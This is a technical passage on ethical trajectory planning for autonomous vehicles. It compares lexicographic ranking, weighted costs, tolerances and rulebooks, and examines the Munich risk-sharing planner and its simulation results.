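Rasekhipour, Khajepour and colleagues (2017), in *A Potential-Field-Based Model Predictive Path Planning Controller for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, added the repulsion to the controller's cost function. For an object that the car must not hit, such as a pedestrian or another vehicle, the repulsion is

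U = a / s^b

Here s is the distance to the object divided by a safe distance, so s = 1 at the edge of the safe zone. For an object straight ahead, the safe distance is

X_safe = X₀ + uT₀ + (Δu)² / (2aₙ)

where X₀ is a minimum gap, u the car's speed, T₀ a time gap that allows for the car's response, Δu the closing speed and aₙ a comfortable rate of braking. The designer chooses how large U should be at the safe distance and at the collision distance, inside which even maximum braking comes too late. Those two values fix a and b.

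For example, a car approaching a stationary object at 20 m/s, with a minimum gap of 5 m, a time gap of 1 second and comfortable braking of 2.5 m/s², has a safe distance of 5 + 20 + 80 = 105 m. With maximum braking of 8 m/s², the collision distance is 25 m. If the designer sets U to 1 at 105 m and 100 at 25 m, b is about 3.2. The repulsion is then about 9 at half the safe distance, and it grows without limit as the car gets closer.

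A speed bump gets a different formula, U = a e^(−bs), which stays finite at contact. With U set to 1 at the safe distance and 10 at the collision distance, U peaks at about 20. The car therefore drives around a bump if it has room and over it otherwise, but stops behind a large stone that it can't pass. Lane markings get a squared penalty, which pushes the car back harder the further it strays.

The vehicle is represented by a dynamic bicycle model, and the controller chooses the front steering angle and the total driving or braking force. Sideways tyre force grows in proportion to slip angle, as in Németh's model, but a constraint keeps the combined force from braking and steering within the tyres' grip. That constraint would have ruled out the swerve in Pickering and Burnham's barrier scene.

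The planner takes as given the shape, position and velocity that the perception software reports for each obstacle, and it puts pedestrians and vehicles in the same category. A designer could give pedestrians a stronger repulsion, but the controller adds all the repulsions together, so this would give pedestrians more weight but not strict priority.

### Ranking the obstacles

Rasekhipour's doctoral thesis, *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, supervised by Khajepour, ranks obstacles by how serious a crash with each would be. It gives each obstacle its own constraint and uses lexicographic optimisation to put the constraints in order of priority.

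Suppose a pedestrian, a car and a wall block the road, and that slack variables s₁, s₂ and s₃ measure how far a motion intrudes on each of them. A ranked controller can then proceed as follows:

1. Find the smallest possible s₁.
2. Among the motions that achieve it, find the smallest s₂.
3. Hold s₁ and s₂ at those values and find the smallest s₃.
4. Hold all three and minimise the ordinary driving cost, such as path error and steering effort.

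If the car can miss the pedestrian, the first step returns zero, and every later step considers only motions that miss the pedestrian. The designer doesn't have to choose penalties large enough to have this effect, as Gerdes and Thornton's three weighted slacks require. If some motion misses all three obstacles, every slack is zero and the fourth step picks an ordinary manoeuvre, so on most journeys the ranking would never change what the car does.

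Designers who rank the objectives still have to decide what each slack variable measures. If s₁ measures only the overlap between the car's path and the pedestrian, the controller ignores impact speed.

To make the controller fast enough, Rasekhipour gave it a quadratic objective and straight-line limits, a form that computers solve quickly. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a single straight line leaves only one side open, so the optimiser misses some paths that the car could drive. This could matter a great deal when a crash seems unavoidable, because one of the missed paths may hit nobody, and the controller would then be ranking victims unnecessarily. Rasekhipour reduced the number of missed paths by repeating the calculation with updated lines.

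Rasekhipour tested the ranking in simulation with a detailed vehicle model, then ran the controller on an automated test vehicle to show that it works in real time and to validate the simulation.

Someone still has to supply the crash costs. A later Waterloo team, including four of the five researchers behind the 2020 controller, built a system to reduce the damage in unavoidable crashes. According to the University of Waterloo's *System can minimize damage when self-driving vehicles crash*, the researchers didn't try to settle whether a car should put its own occupants first. Khajepour said the framework could incorporate ethical rules once carmakers and regulators had agreed on them. But Professional Engineering reported that the system's first rule was to avoid collisions with pedestrians, which already answers part of the question.

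### Three motions and two aims

Suppose a pedestrian has stepped out, an occupied car is in the next lane, and the self-driving car can't avoid putting at least one of them at risk. Reducing the pedestrian's risk ranks first, and reducing the risk to the people in the other car ranks second. The scores in this example are invented.

| Motion | Risk to the pedestrian | Risk to people in the other car |
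|---|---|---|
| Full swerve | 1 | 10 |
| Braking with some steering | 2 | 8 |
| Braking straight | 5 | 0 |

Under the strict ranking, the first optimisation finds a minimum of 1. Only the full swerve achieves it, which leaves the second optimisation with one option, so the car swerves.

A weighted sum multiplies the pedestrian's risk by w and adds the other risk. With w = 1 the totals are 11, 10 and 5, so the car brakes straight, which has the lowest total. With w = 3 they are 13, 14 and 15, so the car swerves. The totals for swerving and braking straight are equal when w + 10 = 5w, which gives w = 2.5. Above that weight, the weighted sum and the ranking both lead the car to swerve.

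Compared with the full swerve, braking straight saves the people in the other car 10 points and adds 4 for the pedestrian, a ratio of 2.5 points saved for each point added. A weight on the pedestrian's points reproduces the ranking only if it is higher than the largest such ratio among the available maneuvers, and that ratio changes with the scene.

No weight w selects the middle motion, because that motion beats the full swerve only if w is below 2 and beats braking straight only if w is above about 2.7. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a known weakness of weighted sums, which can't reach compromises in the non-convex parts of a problem.

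In a convex problem, the car could blend the full swerve with braking straight and get a better result than the middle motion. A blend of three parts full swerve to one part braking straight would score no worse than 2 for the pedestrian and 7.5 for the other car. Driving often doesn't allow such blending, because averaging a path that passes a van on the left with one that passes it on the right gives a path into the back of the van.

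### Small gains and large losses

If braking straight gave the pedestrian a risk of 1.01 instead of 5, a controller with the strict ranking would still swerve. It would add 10 points of risk for the people in the other car to reduce the pedestrian's risk by 0.01. A controller using a weighted sum would do the same only with a weight above 1,000 on the pedestrian's risk. This is the main objection to lexicographic control, and even someone who firmly believes that pedestrians should come first can share it.

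Imperfect sensing would make such cases common. Suppose the software gives an object in the road a 1% chance of being a person and a 99% chance of being a plastic bag. Under a strict ranking, the car must avoid that small risk to a pedestrian, whatever the risk to the people in the other car. If the software instead labels every object with its most likely class, a person mistaken for a bag is ranked last, and the car will hit them to avoid scratching another vehicle. Finite weights would limit the consequences of both mistakes.

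Thresholds partly address the objection. In their study of weights and rankings, Hajieghrary and colleagues count only how much a motion breaks a rule. If the rule is to stay 1.5 m from pedestrians, a gap of 1.5 m and a gap of 2 m both score zero, so the lower-ranked aims decide between them. The objection then applies only where every possible motion breaks the rule, as in an unavoidable crash.

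The other usual reply is a tolerance. Instead of holding the top aim at its minimum V₁*, the second optimisation accepts any motion with

V₁ ≤ V₁* + ε

The original three motions show the effect:

| Rule | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | Brakes straight |
| Weighted sum, w = 3 | Full swerve |
| Strict ranking | Full swerve |
| Ranking with ε = 1 | Brakes with some steering |
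| Ranking with ε = 4 | Brakes straight |

A tolerance of 1 produces the compromise that no weight could. Someone has to choose the tolerance, just as they would a weight, but the tolerance limits the total extra risk to the pedestrian, whereas a weight limits the extra risk per point removed elsewhere.

Within the tolerance, though, the car ignores differences in the pedestrian's risk. With ε = 1, it would raise that risk from 1 to 2 to lower the risk to the people in the other car by 0.01, so the original objection applies again with the two parties swapped. A tolerance is easiest to defend when it is no larger than the error in the risk estimates, because the car then can't tell which of the motions is safer for the pedestrian.

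Replanning can also raise the limit on pedestrian risk. Suppose ε = 3 and the lowest possible pedestrian risk is 1. The limit is then 4, and the car brakes with some steering. A few tenths of a second later, it is too close for a full swerve. Even if the other two scores haven't changed, the lowest remaining pedestrian risk is now 2, so the limit rises to 5 and the car straightens up and brakes. The pedestrian ends up with a risk of 5, which the first calculation had ruled out. For the tolerance to hold over a whole manoeuvre, the designer has to carry the original limit forward.

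### Rulebooks and rules without a rank

A lexicographic order ranks every aim against every other. Censi and colleagues relaxed this requirement in 2019 with a formal rulebook that assigns a number to how badly a motion breaks each rule and can leave some rules unranked against each other.

For example, a rulebook could rank avoiding collisions above both staying in lane and giving cyclists 1.5 m of room, without ranking those two against each other. One path crosses the centre line by 0.5 m and gives the cyclist the full 1.5 m. Another stays in lane and passes at 1.2 m. If neither causes a collision, neither ranks above the other. A third path that crosses the line by 0.5 m and still passes at 1.2 m ranks below both, because it is worse than each of them on one rule and better on none.

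Leaving two rules unranked is different from giving them equal weight, since equal weights would still trade 10 cm of lane-crossing against 10 cm of clearance. Leaving rules unranked lets a regulator state only the priorities that people agree on, which is also useful where the law forbids ranking people against each other. But the car still has to take one path, and Halder and colleagues point out that rulebooks can leave several incomparable solutions, which raises the question of how to select one. If the software then picks the quickest path, the cyclist's clearance is decided by travel time.

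Even a complete order becomes hard to manage as rules are added. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* ranks motions by the importance of the rules they satisfy. It describes such hierarchies as easier to interpret than reward formulas, but notes that they make planning combinatorially harder. If a motion can only keep or break each rule, 10 rules allow 1,024 combinations and 25 rules allow more than 33 million. Recording only whether each rule is kept or broken also treats crossing a line by 1 cm the same as crossing it by 1 m.

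*Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) approaches the ranking gradually, with algorithms that borrow from continuation methods, which solve an easy version of a problem and then change it step by step into the hard one. In a couple of practical examples, the algorithms found motions that followed as many of the important rules as possible, including where other approaches failed to.

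### Ranking with formulas about time

Many traffic rules concern a whole manoeuvre. A car overtaking a broken-down vehicle has to leave its lane, so "stay in lane" is too strict, and the rule should instead require the car to return. Signal temporal logic can express these rules as formulas, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A number called robustness measures how well a motion satisfies each formula.

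The standard robustness of "always keep at least 0.5 m clear" is the worst margin over the whole motion, while that of "eventually return to the lane" is the best margin at any moment. If the clearances at four successive moments are 2.0, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9 m, the robustness of the clearance rule is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 m, a violation of 10 cm. Because this value depends only on the worst moment, a car that comes too close for a tenth of a second scores the same as one that stays that close for three seconds. Halder and colleagues therefore propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing.

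Their main contribution is a way to enforce a strict ranking in a single optimisation. They round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and pack the levels into one whole number, with the highest-priority aim in the leading binary digits. With eight levels per aim, each aim takes three binary digits. A motion at level 2 on the first aim and level 7 on the second becomes 010 111, which is 23. A motion at levels 3 and 0 becomes 011 000, which is 24. The first motion is chosen because its number is lower, as the ranking requires, however badly it does on the second aim.

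This amounts to using very large weights, which Gerdes and Thornton warned against, but it avoids some of the problems because the solver doesn't follow gradients. Halder and colleagues use model predictive path integral control, which simulates many input sequences and moves towards those with better scores. The usual version always adds a squared penalty on steering and braking inputs. They removed this penalty, which would have been an extra preference outside the ranking.

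The rounding also acts as a tolerance. In their example, a car can pass a broken-down vehicle along several paths. One path leads to a collision, and another makes the most progress but never returns to the lane. A third, the best of the set, makes similar progress and does return. If progress ranked above returning to the lane, a controller using exact values would choose the second path because it gets slightly further, even though it stays on the wrong side of the road. With rounding, the two paths can count as equal on progress, and the controller then chooses the one that returns to the lane.

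Fixed levels don't move when a motion becomes impossible, so they avoid the creeping limit of the ε method. But the boundaries between levels are arbitrary. If one level ends at a risk of 0.10, the difference between 0.099 and 0.101 is decisive, while 0.101 and 0.199 may count as the same. Halder and colleagues use levels of unequal size, so a designer can make them narrow where small differences matter. Small differences across a boundary are still decisive, so choosing where to put the boundaries is another ethical decision.

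### When weights can stand in for a ranking

Ranked control would be cheaper if ordinary weights could do the job. According to Halder and colleagues, no single score preserves a lexicographic order in general. For convex problems, Hajieghrary and colleagues work out exactly which weights do. Let z* be the motion that the strict ranking selects, Vᵢ the violation at level i, and J the remaining performance cost. The weights reproduce the ranking if and only if

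J(z) + Σ wᵢVᵢ(z) ≥ J(z*) + Σ wᵢVᵢ(z*)

for every motion z that the car could make. In the three-motion example, with the risk to the other car as J, this gives w ≥ 2.5, with a tie at exactly 2.5.

Because the performance term J has a fixed coefficient of 1, the weights must be large enough relative to J as well as in the right proportion to one another. Designers usually consider only the proportions, which is why the rule of making each tier's weight ten times the next can fail. In the scenes that limited the weights, comfort needed a weight of at least about 89, but the rule gave it 10.

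When the penalties and constraints are linear, the suitable weights form a region with flat sides, and a small calculation finds a set of weights well inside it. Hajieghrary and colleagues checked this construction against direct optimisation on 1,000 random problems. They then tested the calibrated weights with a rulebook of 25 rules in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. The calibrated weights roughly doubled the precision on events involving legal rules, compared with the usual weights.

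The full sequence of optimisations, which served as the reference, respected the priorities as expected in 12 of 16 test scenarios. The reported p-value of 0.0384 is the chance of getting at least 12 heads in 16 coin tosses, so the result is modest support.

Because calibrated weights go out of date almost immediately, Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest running the weighted version with a monitor and switching to the full sequence when the weights no longer match the ranking. Their monitor caught only some of these mismatches, so the car would sometimes follow the wrong priorities without warning.

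### Ten decisions a second

Hajieghrary and colleagues' tiered-slack controller groups nine families of driving rules into four tiers and plans 3 seconds ahead every 100 ms. Its reported median solving time is 28 ms, and its maximum is 104 ms. A strict ranking with four tiers and a final performance stage would need about 140 ms if each stage took the median time, which is more than the 100 ms available. Ranked controllers for robot limbs can run a thousand times a second, but they solve much simpler quadratic problems.

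The maximum of 104 ms is slightly too long for a controller that runs ten cycles a second. To limit delays, the controller stops the solver after 90 ms, takes the best answer so far and runs it through the vehicle model to make sure the car can follow it. The solver failed in 0.58% of cycles, or about once every 17 seconds on average, and the controller used a fallback instead. Hajieghrary and colleagues don't present the controller as formally safe, although *Learning to Drive Ethically* attributes "verifiable safety guarantees" to control methods in general.

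This design ranks types of rule, while the Waterloo controllers rank the things a car might hit. Its collision formula is the same for every road user:

d_safe² − d² ≤ s

Here d is the distance between the centres of the car and the other road user, and s is the slack. The controller gives a pedestrian no priority over a truck. It also tracks only three other road users at a time, so a crowded street requires some way of choosing which three.

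To save time, all the rules in a tier share one slack at each moment, so a violation of one rule can allow violations of others at no extra penalty. If the safe distance is 3 m and the car can't avoid coming within 2.5 m of a cyclist, the slack is 3² − 2.5² = 2.75. The car can then come within 2.5 m of a second person at the same moment without increasing the penalty. The road-edge rule is in the same tier and, as written, uses metres, so the car could also exceed that limit by up to 2.75 m with no added penalty. Separate slacks would prevent this but make the optimization problem larger.

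In scenes from Waymo's driving data, the controller followed safety and traffic rules about as well as human drivers on average, but compliance fell by 2.9 percentage points on avoiding non-drivable surfaces, 2.3 points on speed limits and 2.1 points on staying within the drivable area. These drops occurred mainly in scenes where the car's path differed most from the human driver's. The shared slack could be one reason for the two road-surface results, though the study doesn't test this.

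The comparison with human drivers also makes the controller look slightly better than it is. Its cost function lightly penalises deviation from the path the human driver took in the recording, and one of its second-tier rules limits how far the car may stray from that path. On a real road, the reference path would have to come from the car's own planner.

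## Sharing risk among road users: the Munich trajectory planner

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) built a planner that divides risk among everyone near the car, including its passengers. A strict ranking, by contrast, protects the people at the top, whatever that does to everyone below them. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents the planner, which the researchers designed to follow the recommendations of a European Commission expert group. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), corrects one of the formulas and reports further simulations.

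The dissertation starts with a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left makes the cyclist safer but the car's passengers less safe, because a truck is much heavier than a car. Even in ordinary driving, when no crash is imminent, the car's position in its lane affects how risk is divided between the cyclist and the passengers. Geisslinger worries that manufacturers have an incentive to favour their own passengers at the cyclist's expense.

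### A menu of trajectories

A trajectory is a path together with the speed at each point along it. Ten times a second, the planner generates a set of trajectories for the next 2 seconds by combining several sideways positions with several final speeds. Five positions and five speeds, for example, give 25 trajectories. The planner then works through four steps:

1. Estimate the risk that each trajectory creates for each road user.
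2. Sort the trajectories into four validity levels.
3. Calculate a cost for every trajectory in the best level that contains any.
4. Follow the cheapest one for a tenth of a second, then start again.

Geisslinger preferred this method to an optimiser because scoring a list of trajectories puts no restrictions on the cost function, which can include maximums and absolute differences. The list can also include trajectories on both sides of an obstacle, so the planner doesn't have to pick a side first, as Rasekhipour's controller did. But the best manoeuvre may fall between two of the listed trajectories.

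### From a predicted position to a risk

To estimate collision probabilities, the planner uses a neural network that predicts where each road user will be, based on up to 2 seconds of past positions and an image of the road layout. For each future moment, the network gives a two-dimensional normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on the road user's most likely position. The planner then adds up the probability of all the positions in which the road user and the self-driving car would overlap.

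Suppose the network predicts that a cyclist will be 2.0 m to the side of the car's centre line as the car draws level, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the cyclist 0.6 m, they touch when the distance between their centres is less than 1.2 m. That is 1.6 standard deviations below the predicted distance, so the probability of a collision is 5.5%. If the car moves 0.3 m further away, the probability drops to 1.4%.

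A bell curve never falls to zero, so some of the predicted probability lands on pavements and inside buildings, where a vehicle can't go. Geisslinger notes that the probabilities on the road therefore add up to less than 1, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision.

For harm, Geisslinger and colleagues fitted a formula to crash records from the American road safety agency, NHTSA. It starts from the sudden change in a road user's velocity during the impact. For road user A, in a collision with B, this is

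Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the relative speed, and the fraction assigns the larger share of it to the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. The harm is then

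H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from near 0 to near 1 as the change in velocity grows. The researchers estimated the coefficients c₀ and c₁ separately for vehicle occupants and unprotected road users, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H is the probability of an injury at level 3 ("serious") or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 to 6.

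Pickering and Burnham had to decide for themselves how much crush in a car is equivalent to a given impact speed with a pedestrian. In the Munich planner, injury records determine both curves, and a harm of 0.2 means the same thing for a driver as for a cyclist. But the formula treats a badly broken leg and a death alike, since both are at level 3 or above. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this because they didn't want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. As a result, once serious injury is almost certain, H barely rises with speed, even though the chance of death keeps rising.

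The formula leaves out age, gender and damage to property. The researchers also removed a bias in the records, which made a crash on the driver's side look worse than the same crash on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is more likely to be occupied. The car still can't tell how many people another vehicle is carrying, so it counts a full bus as one road user, the same as a car with only a driver.

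Multiplying probability by harm gives a risk for each moment of the trajectory. The planner keeps only the highest:

R = max over time of p(t) × H(t)

Adding up the risk at each moment would count the same crash many times, since a cyclist who has swerved into the car's path after 1.0 seconds is probably still there after 1.1. Taking the maximum ignores how long the risk lasts, so driving beside a cyclist for 2 seconds gets the same score as passing quickly at the same distance.

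In the example of the truck and the cyclist, we assume a harm of 0.4 for the cyclist and 0.05 for the car's passengers. We also assume that the probability of colliding with the truck rises from 0.2% to 3.4% when the car moves towards it.

| Car's position | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to the passengers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the gap | 5.5% × 0.4 = 0.022 | 0.2% × 0.05 = 0.0001 | 0.022 |
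| 0.3 m towards the truck | 1.4% × 0.4 = 0.006 | 3.4% × 0.05 = 0.0017 | 0.007 |

Moving away from the cyclist cuts the combined risk by two thirds but makes the passengers' risk about 15 times as high. A planner that minimized only the passengers' risk would keep the car in the middle or move it closer to the cyclist.

### A cap on acceptable risk

Before comparing costs, the planner sorts the trajectories. The lowest validity level contains those the car physically can't drive. Above it are trajectories that lead to a predicted collision, then those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, R_max, and at the top the valid ones. If there are any valid trajectories, the planner chooses among them by a weighted sum:

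J_total = J_Risk + J_Mobility + J_Comfort

If no valid trajectory exists, the planner drops the terms for travel time and comfort and minimises J_Risk alone until one becomes available again. The planner therefore puts the levels in strict order and applies the weights only within a level.

The car's passengers may face risks from several other road users, so for this test the planner combines those risks as 1 − Π(1 − Rᵢ). For example, risks of 0.02 and 0.03 combine to 0.0494.

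Geisslinger tested the cap in a scenario where a car follows a slow scooter along a country road while a stream of trucks comes the other way. Without a cap, the car overtook, because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighed the risk. With R_max at 10⁻⁷, all the overtaking trajectories exceeded the cap, so the car stayed behind the scooter even though the planner had no explicit rule about overtaking.

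The cap works only if the plan extends far enough to include the danger. Geisslinger found that 1 second was too short to assess overtaking. Even a 2-second plan would miss a collision between a car and an oncoming truck that are 150 m apart and both travelling at 20 m/s, because they would meet after almost 4 seconds.

The size of R_max is also hard to interpret. A car that ran a risk of exactly 10⁻⁵ in every two seconds of driving would seriously injure someone about once every 56 hours. At 10⁻⁷ it would do so about once every 5,600 hours, which is still far more often than human drivers do. These values make sense only as peaks the car rarely reaches, so a regulator who approved a value for R_max would also need to know how often the car came near it.

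### Four principles in one formula

The risk cost combines four principles. With n road users, the corrected formula is

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

where the w's are weights and the terms are:

- **Total risk:** J_B = ΣRᵢ / n, the average of everyone's risk. The researchers call this the Bayes principle.
- **Equality:** J_E = Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / [n(n − 1) / 2], the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over every pair.
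- **Greatest harm:** J_M = (max Hᵢ)^γ, the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. This "maximin" principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by how its worst-off members fare.
- **Responsibility:** J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ, a discount for the risk of people who caused the danger, with each r at least 0 and less than 1.

Geisslinger justifies the mixture with invented choices meant to show that each principle fails on its own. A planner that only minimised total risk would give one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm and another person none, rather than give both a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. A planner that only equalised risk would choose certain, maximal harm for two people over a 10% chance of slight harm for one of them. A planner that only minimised the greatest harm would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of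 a harm of 1.0 for each person. But if a harm of 1.0 means death, many people would prefer the certain injury in this last case.

The next example shows how equality can change a decision. Trajectory A puts risks of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.02 on three people, and trajectory B puts 0.05 on each. The greatest harm is the same on both trajectories and nobody is responsible for the danger, so only the first two terms matter. For A, the differences in risk between each pair of people are 0.06, 0.06 and 0, which average 0.04.

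| Trajectory | Average risk | Average difference | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.02, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| B: 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

B has the higher average risk, but the planner chooses it whenever the weight on equality is more than a quarter of the weight on total risk. In the dissertation, Geisslinger uses weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for greatest harm, taken from an online survey. With those weights, A scores 0.0260 and B scores 0.0265, so the planner chooses A, which has the lower score.

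The equality term can also favour a trajectory that is worse for somebody and better for nobody. Suppose one person has a risk of 0.02 and two others have 0.08. With equal weights, the cost is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. Raising the safest person's risk to 0.08 lowers the cost to 0.08. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Raising the lowest risk by a small amount x adds w_B x / n to the total-risk term and takes 2w_E x / n off the equality term. The planner therefore levels down whenever w_E is more than half of w_B, as it is with equal weights. In the survey weights, w_E is safely below that limit.

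In the greatest-harm term, harms are much larger numbers than risks because they aren't multiplied by a small probability, so the researchers use the exponent γ to bring them into a similar range. But the exponent also changes how much harms count relative to one another. A harm of 0.5 counts twice as much as a harm of 0.25 when γ = 1, and about 1,000 times as much when γ = 10. Choosing γ is therefore an ethical decision as well as a numerical one, like choosing Pickering and Burnham's factorial scale.

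Averaging over road users also makes each person's risk count for less in heavier traffic. The researchers divide by n so that the costs don't grow with the number of road users. But a cyclist with a risk of 0.04 then adds 0.02 to J_B when the planner counts two road users, and only 0.005 when it counts eight, even if the six extra are distant cars in no danger. The equality term shrinks in the same proportion, while the penalty for lost time stays the same, so the car becomes more likely to squeeze past the cyclist on a busier road. R_max limits this effect because the planner applies it before averaging.

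### Discounting the risk of those who cause it

Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for holding a road user responsible. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The planner calculates the area each road user could reach both physically and legally, and a collision outside that area adds to their responsibility. The second is the danger a vehicle's mass poses on the road, so drivers carry a small responsibility even when they do nothing wrong. The third is having had room to avoid the crash, as the driver behind usually has in a rear-end collision.

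The 2022 preprint misprints the formula's last term as −w_B J_B, which cancels the total-risk term, although the text describes a deduction for responsibility. Replacing J_B with J_R in the last term isn't enough, because J_B is an average and J_R is a sum. With four road users, a cyclist's risk enters J_B with a factor of 1/4. If the cyclist's responsibility is 0.5, the last term subtracts the same risk with a factor of 1/2, so the car would lower its cost by endangering the cyclist. The dissertation divides the deduction by n, which leaves a factor of (1 − r) / n. This factor is always positive, so Geisslinger argues that the car will never try to punish anyone.

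The equality term can still produce that result. If the responsible cyclist has the lowest risk of anyone in the scene, raising that risk makes the risks more equal. With the survey weights, the gain in equality outweighs the discounted risk when r is above about 0.55. A designer could prevent this by limiting r further or by also applying the discount to the equality term.

Nobody has yet chosen values for r. Geisslinger thinks that running a red light should count for more than failing to signal, but leaves the numbers to later research. Even with agreed numbers, the software would sometimes assign responsibility to the wrong person. A driver who swerves into the car's path may be avoiding a third vehicle that the car's sensors can't detect. Geisslinger and colleagues also mention a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker. The software could not distinguish this pedestrian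 from a careless one.

D'Amato and colleagues' principles give responsibility much more weight than the Munich planner does. They forbid swerving into a driver who has done nothing wrong, whereas the planner only adjusts the penalty for doing so.

### Two thousand scenarios

The researchers tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for comparing planners. Some were taken from recorded traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. They are difficult enough that the winning planners in a 2023 competition solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other.

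In the 2022 study, the ethical planner gave equal weights to total risk, equality and greatest harm. A selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest for each group of people. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for everyone. The car's own risks were similar under both, but the risks to other people, especially vulnerable road users, were much lower under the ethical planner.

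The simulated crashes gave weaker support because total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

Geisslinger ran the scenarios again for the dissertation, using the survey weights and testing each principle alone. The table gives the accumulated harm. The figure for "other road users" is the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

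| Planner | Car's own occupants | Vulnerable road users | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Combined ("ethical") | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

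Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91. It increased harm to the self-driving car's occupants by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles by 1.07. Most of the added harm therefore fell on people who had not chosen to ride in a car with these priorities, although Geisslinger describes the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the self-driving car.

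Minimising total risk alone protected vulnerable road users almost as well as the full combination and caused slightly less harm overall. Most of the improvement over the selfish planner seems to come from counting other people's risk at all. The equality principle protected vulnerable road users best, but caused over a third more total harm than minimising total risk alone. The greatest-harm principle alone was hardly better than ignoring risk.

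None of these differences is very reliable. Harm to one person in a single crash can't exceed 1, so the 1.91 improvement for vulnerable road users could come from as few as two crashes.

The two measures also give opposite results for the self-driving car. It was the safest place to be under all the planners when judged by the 100 highest risks, but the most dangerous when judged by accumulated harm. Geisslinger explains that the self-driving car could hit walls and road edges, while the other vehicles followed scripts that kept them clear of both. The average risk calculated for the car was 49% higher with the combined planner than with the selfish one, but the car's occupants suffered only 6% more harm. So a regulator shouldn't treat a planner's own risk figures as a record of its safety.

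Capping the acceptable risk reduced total harm more than any way of dividing the risk. With R_max at 10⁻⁵, the combined planner's total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, a reduction about ten times the difference between the combined and selfish planners. Tightening the cap to 10⁻⁶ raised the harm to 12.73. The average speed rose slightly, from 8.68 m/s with a cap of 10⁻³ to 8.75 m/s with a cap of 10⁻⁶, although a stricter cap should make a car slow down.

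Geisslinger suspects the cause is the scripted traffic, which never reacts and so may hit a slowing car from behind, as in Li and colleagues' replay tests. The evaluation leaves out responsibility because other road users can't brake or steer away, so avoiding a collision is always up to the self-driving car.

### What the risk figures leave out

The planner accounts for uncertainty only in where other road users will go, and treats their present positions, speeds and types as known. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, none of the formulas include that person's risk. If they mistake a cyclist for a motorcyclist or a car, the planner uses the wrong mass and perhaps the wrong harm curve. The simulated car also follows its planned trajectory perfectly, but a real one would drift, and in the cyclist example a drift of 0.3 m changed the collision probability by a factor of four.

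The planner also counts only collisions that involve the self-driving car. If the car pulls out and makes one driver brake, and a second driver then hits the first, the planner doesn't count that crash. Geisslinger leaves out these knock-on risks partly because predicting how drivers respond to one another takes too much computing time. In related work, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) found that risk calculated from another road user's point of view generally differs from risk calculated from the car's, so reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the other.

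Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in 2022 as an example and don't claim that these are the right ones. They think society should set both the weights and R_max. This leaves much of the car's behavior undecided, because the examples above show that ordinary-looking weights can reverse a choice or make the car level down.

### Share the risk or just brake?

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the Munich planner in 2023 and published a book on the wider subject, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, in 2025. In it, they defend thought experiments in which the outcomes are certain. They conclude that a car may change direction to avoid a greater harm, but may not use a person as a means of stopping a crash. They also want regulators to combine moral theory with public opinion, and to use human rights to settle unclear cases.

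Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, replies from an engineer's point of view. Hölzer works on automated driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg. Hölzer objects that the book sets probabilities aside when defending the thought experiments, yet its advice to regulators is that "probabilities matter". A usable rule has to specify how much a probability counts and how to weigh injuries of different severity. The Munich planner specifies both, though people may disagree with its choices.

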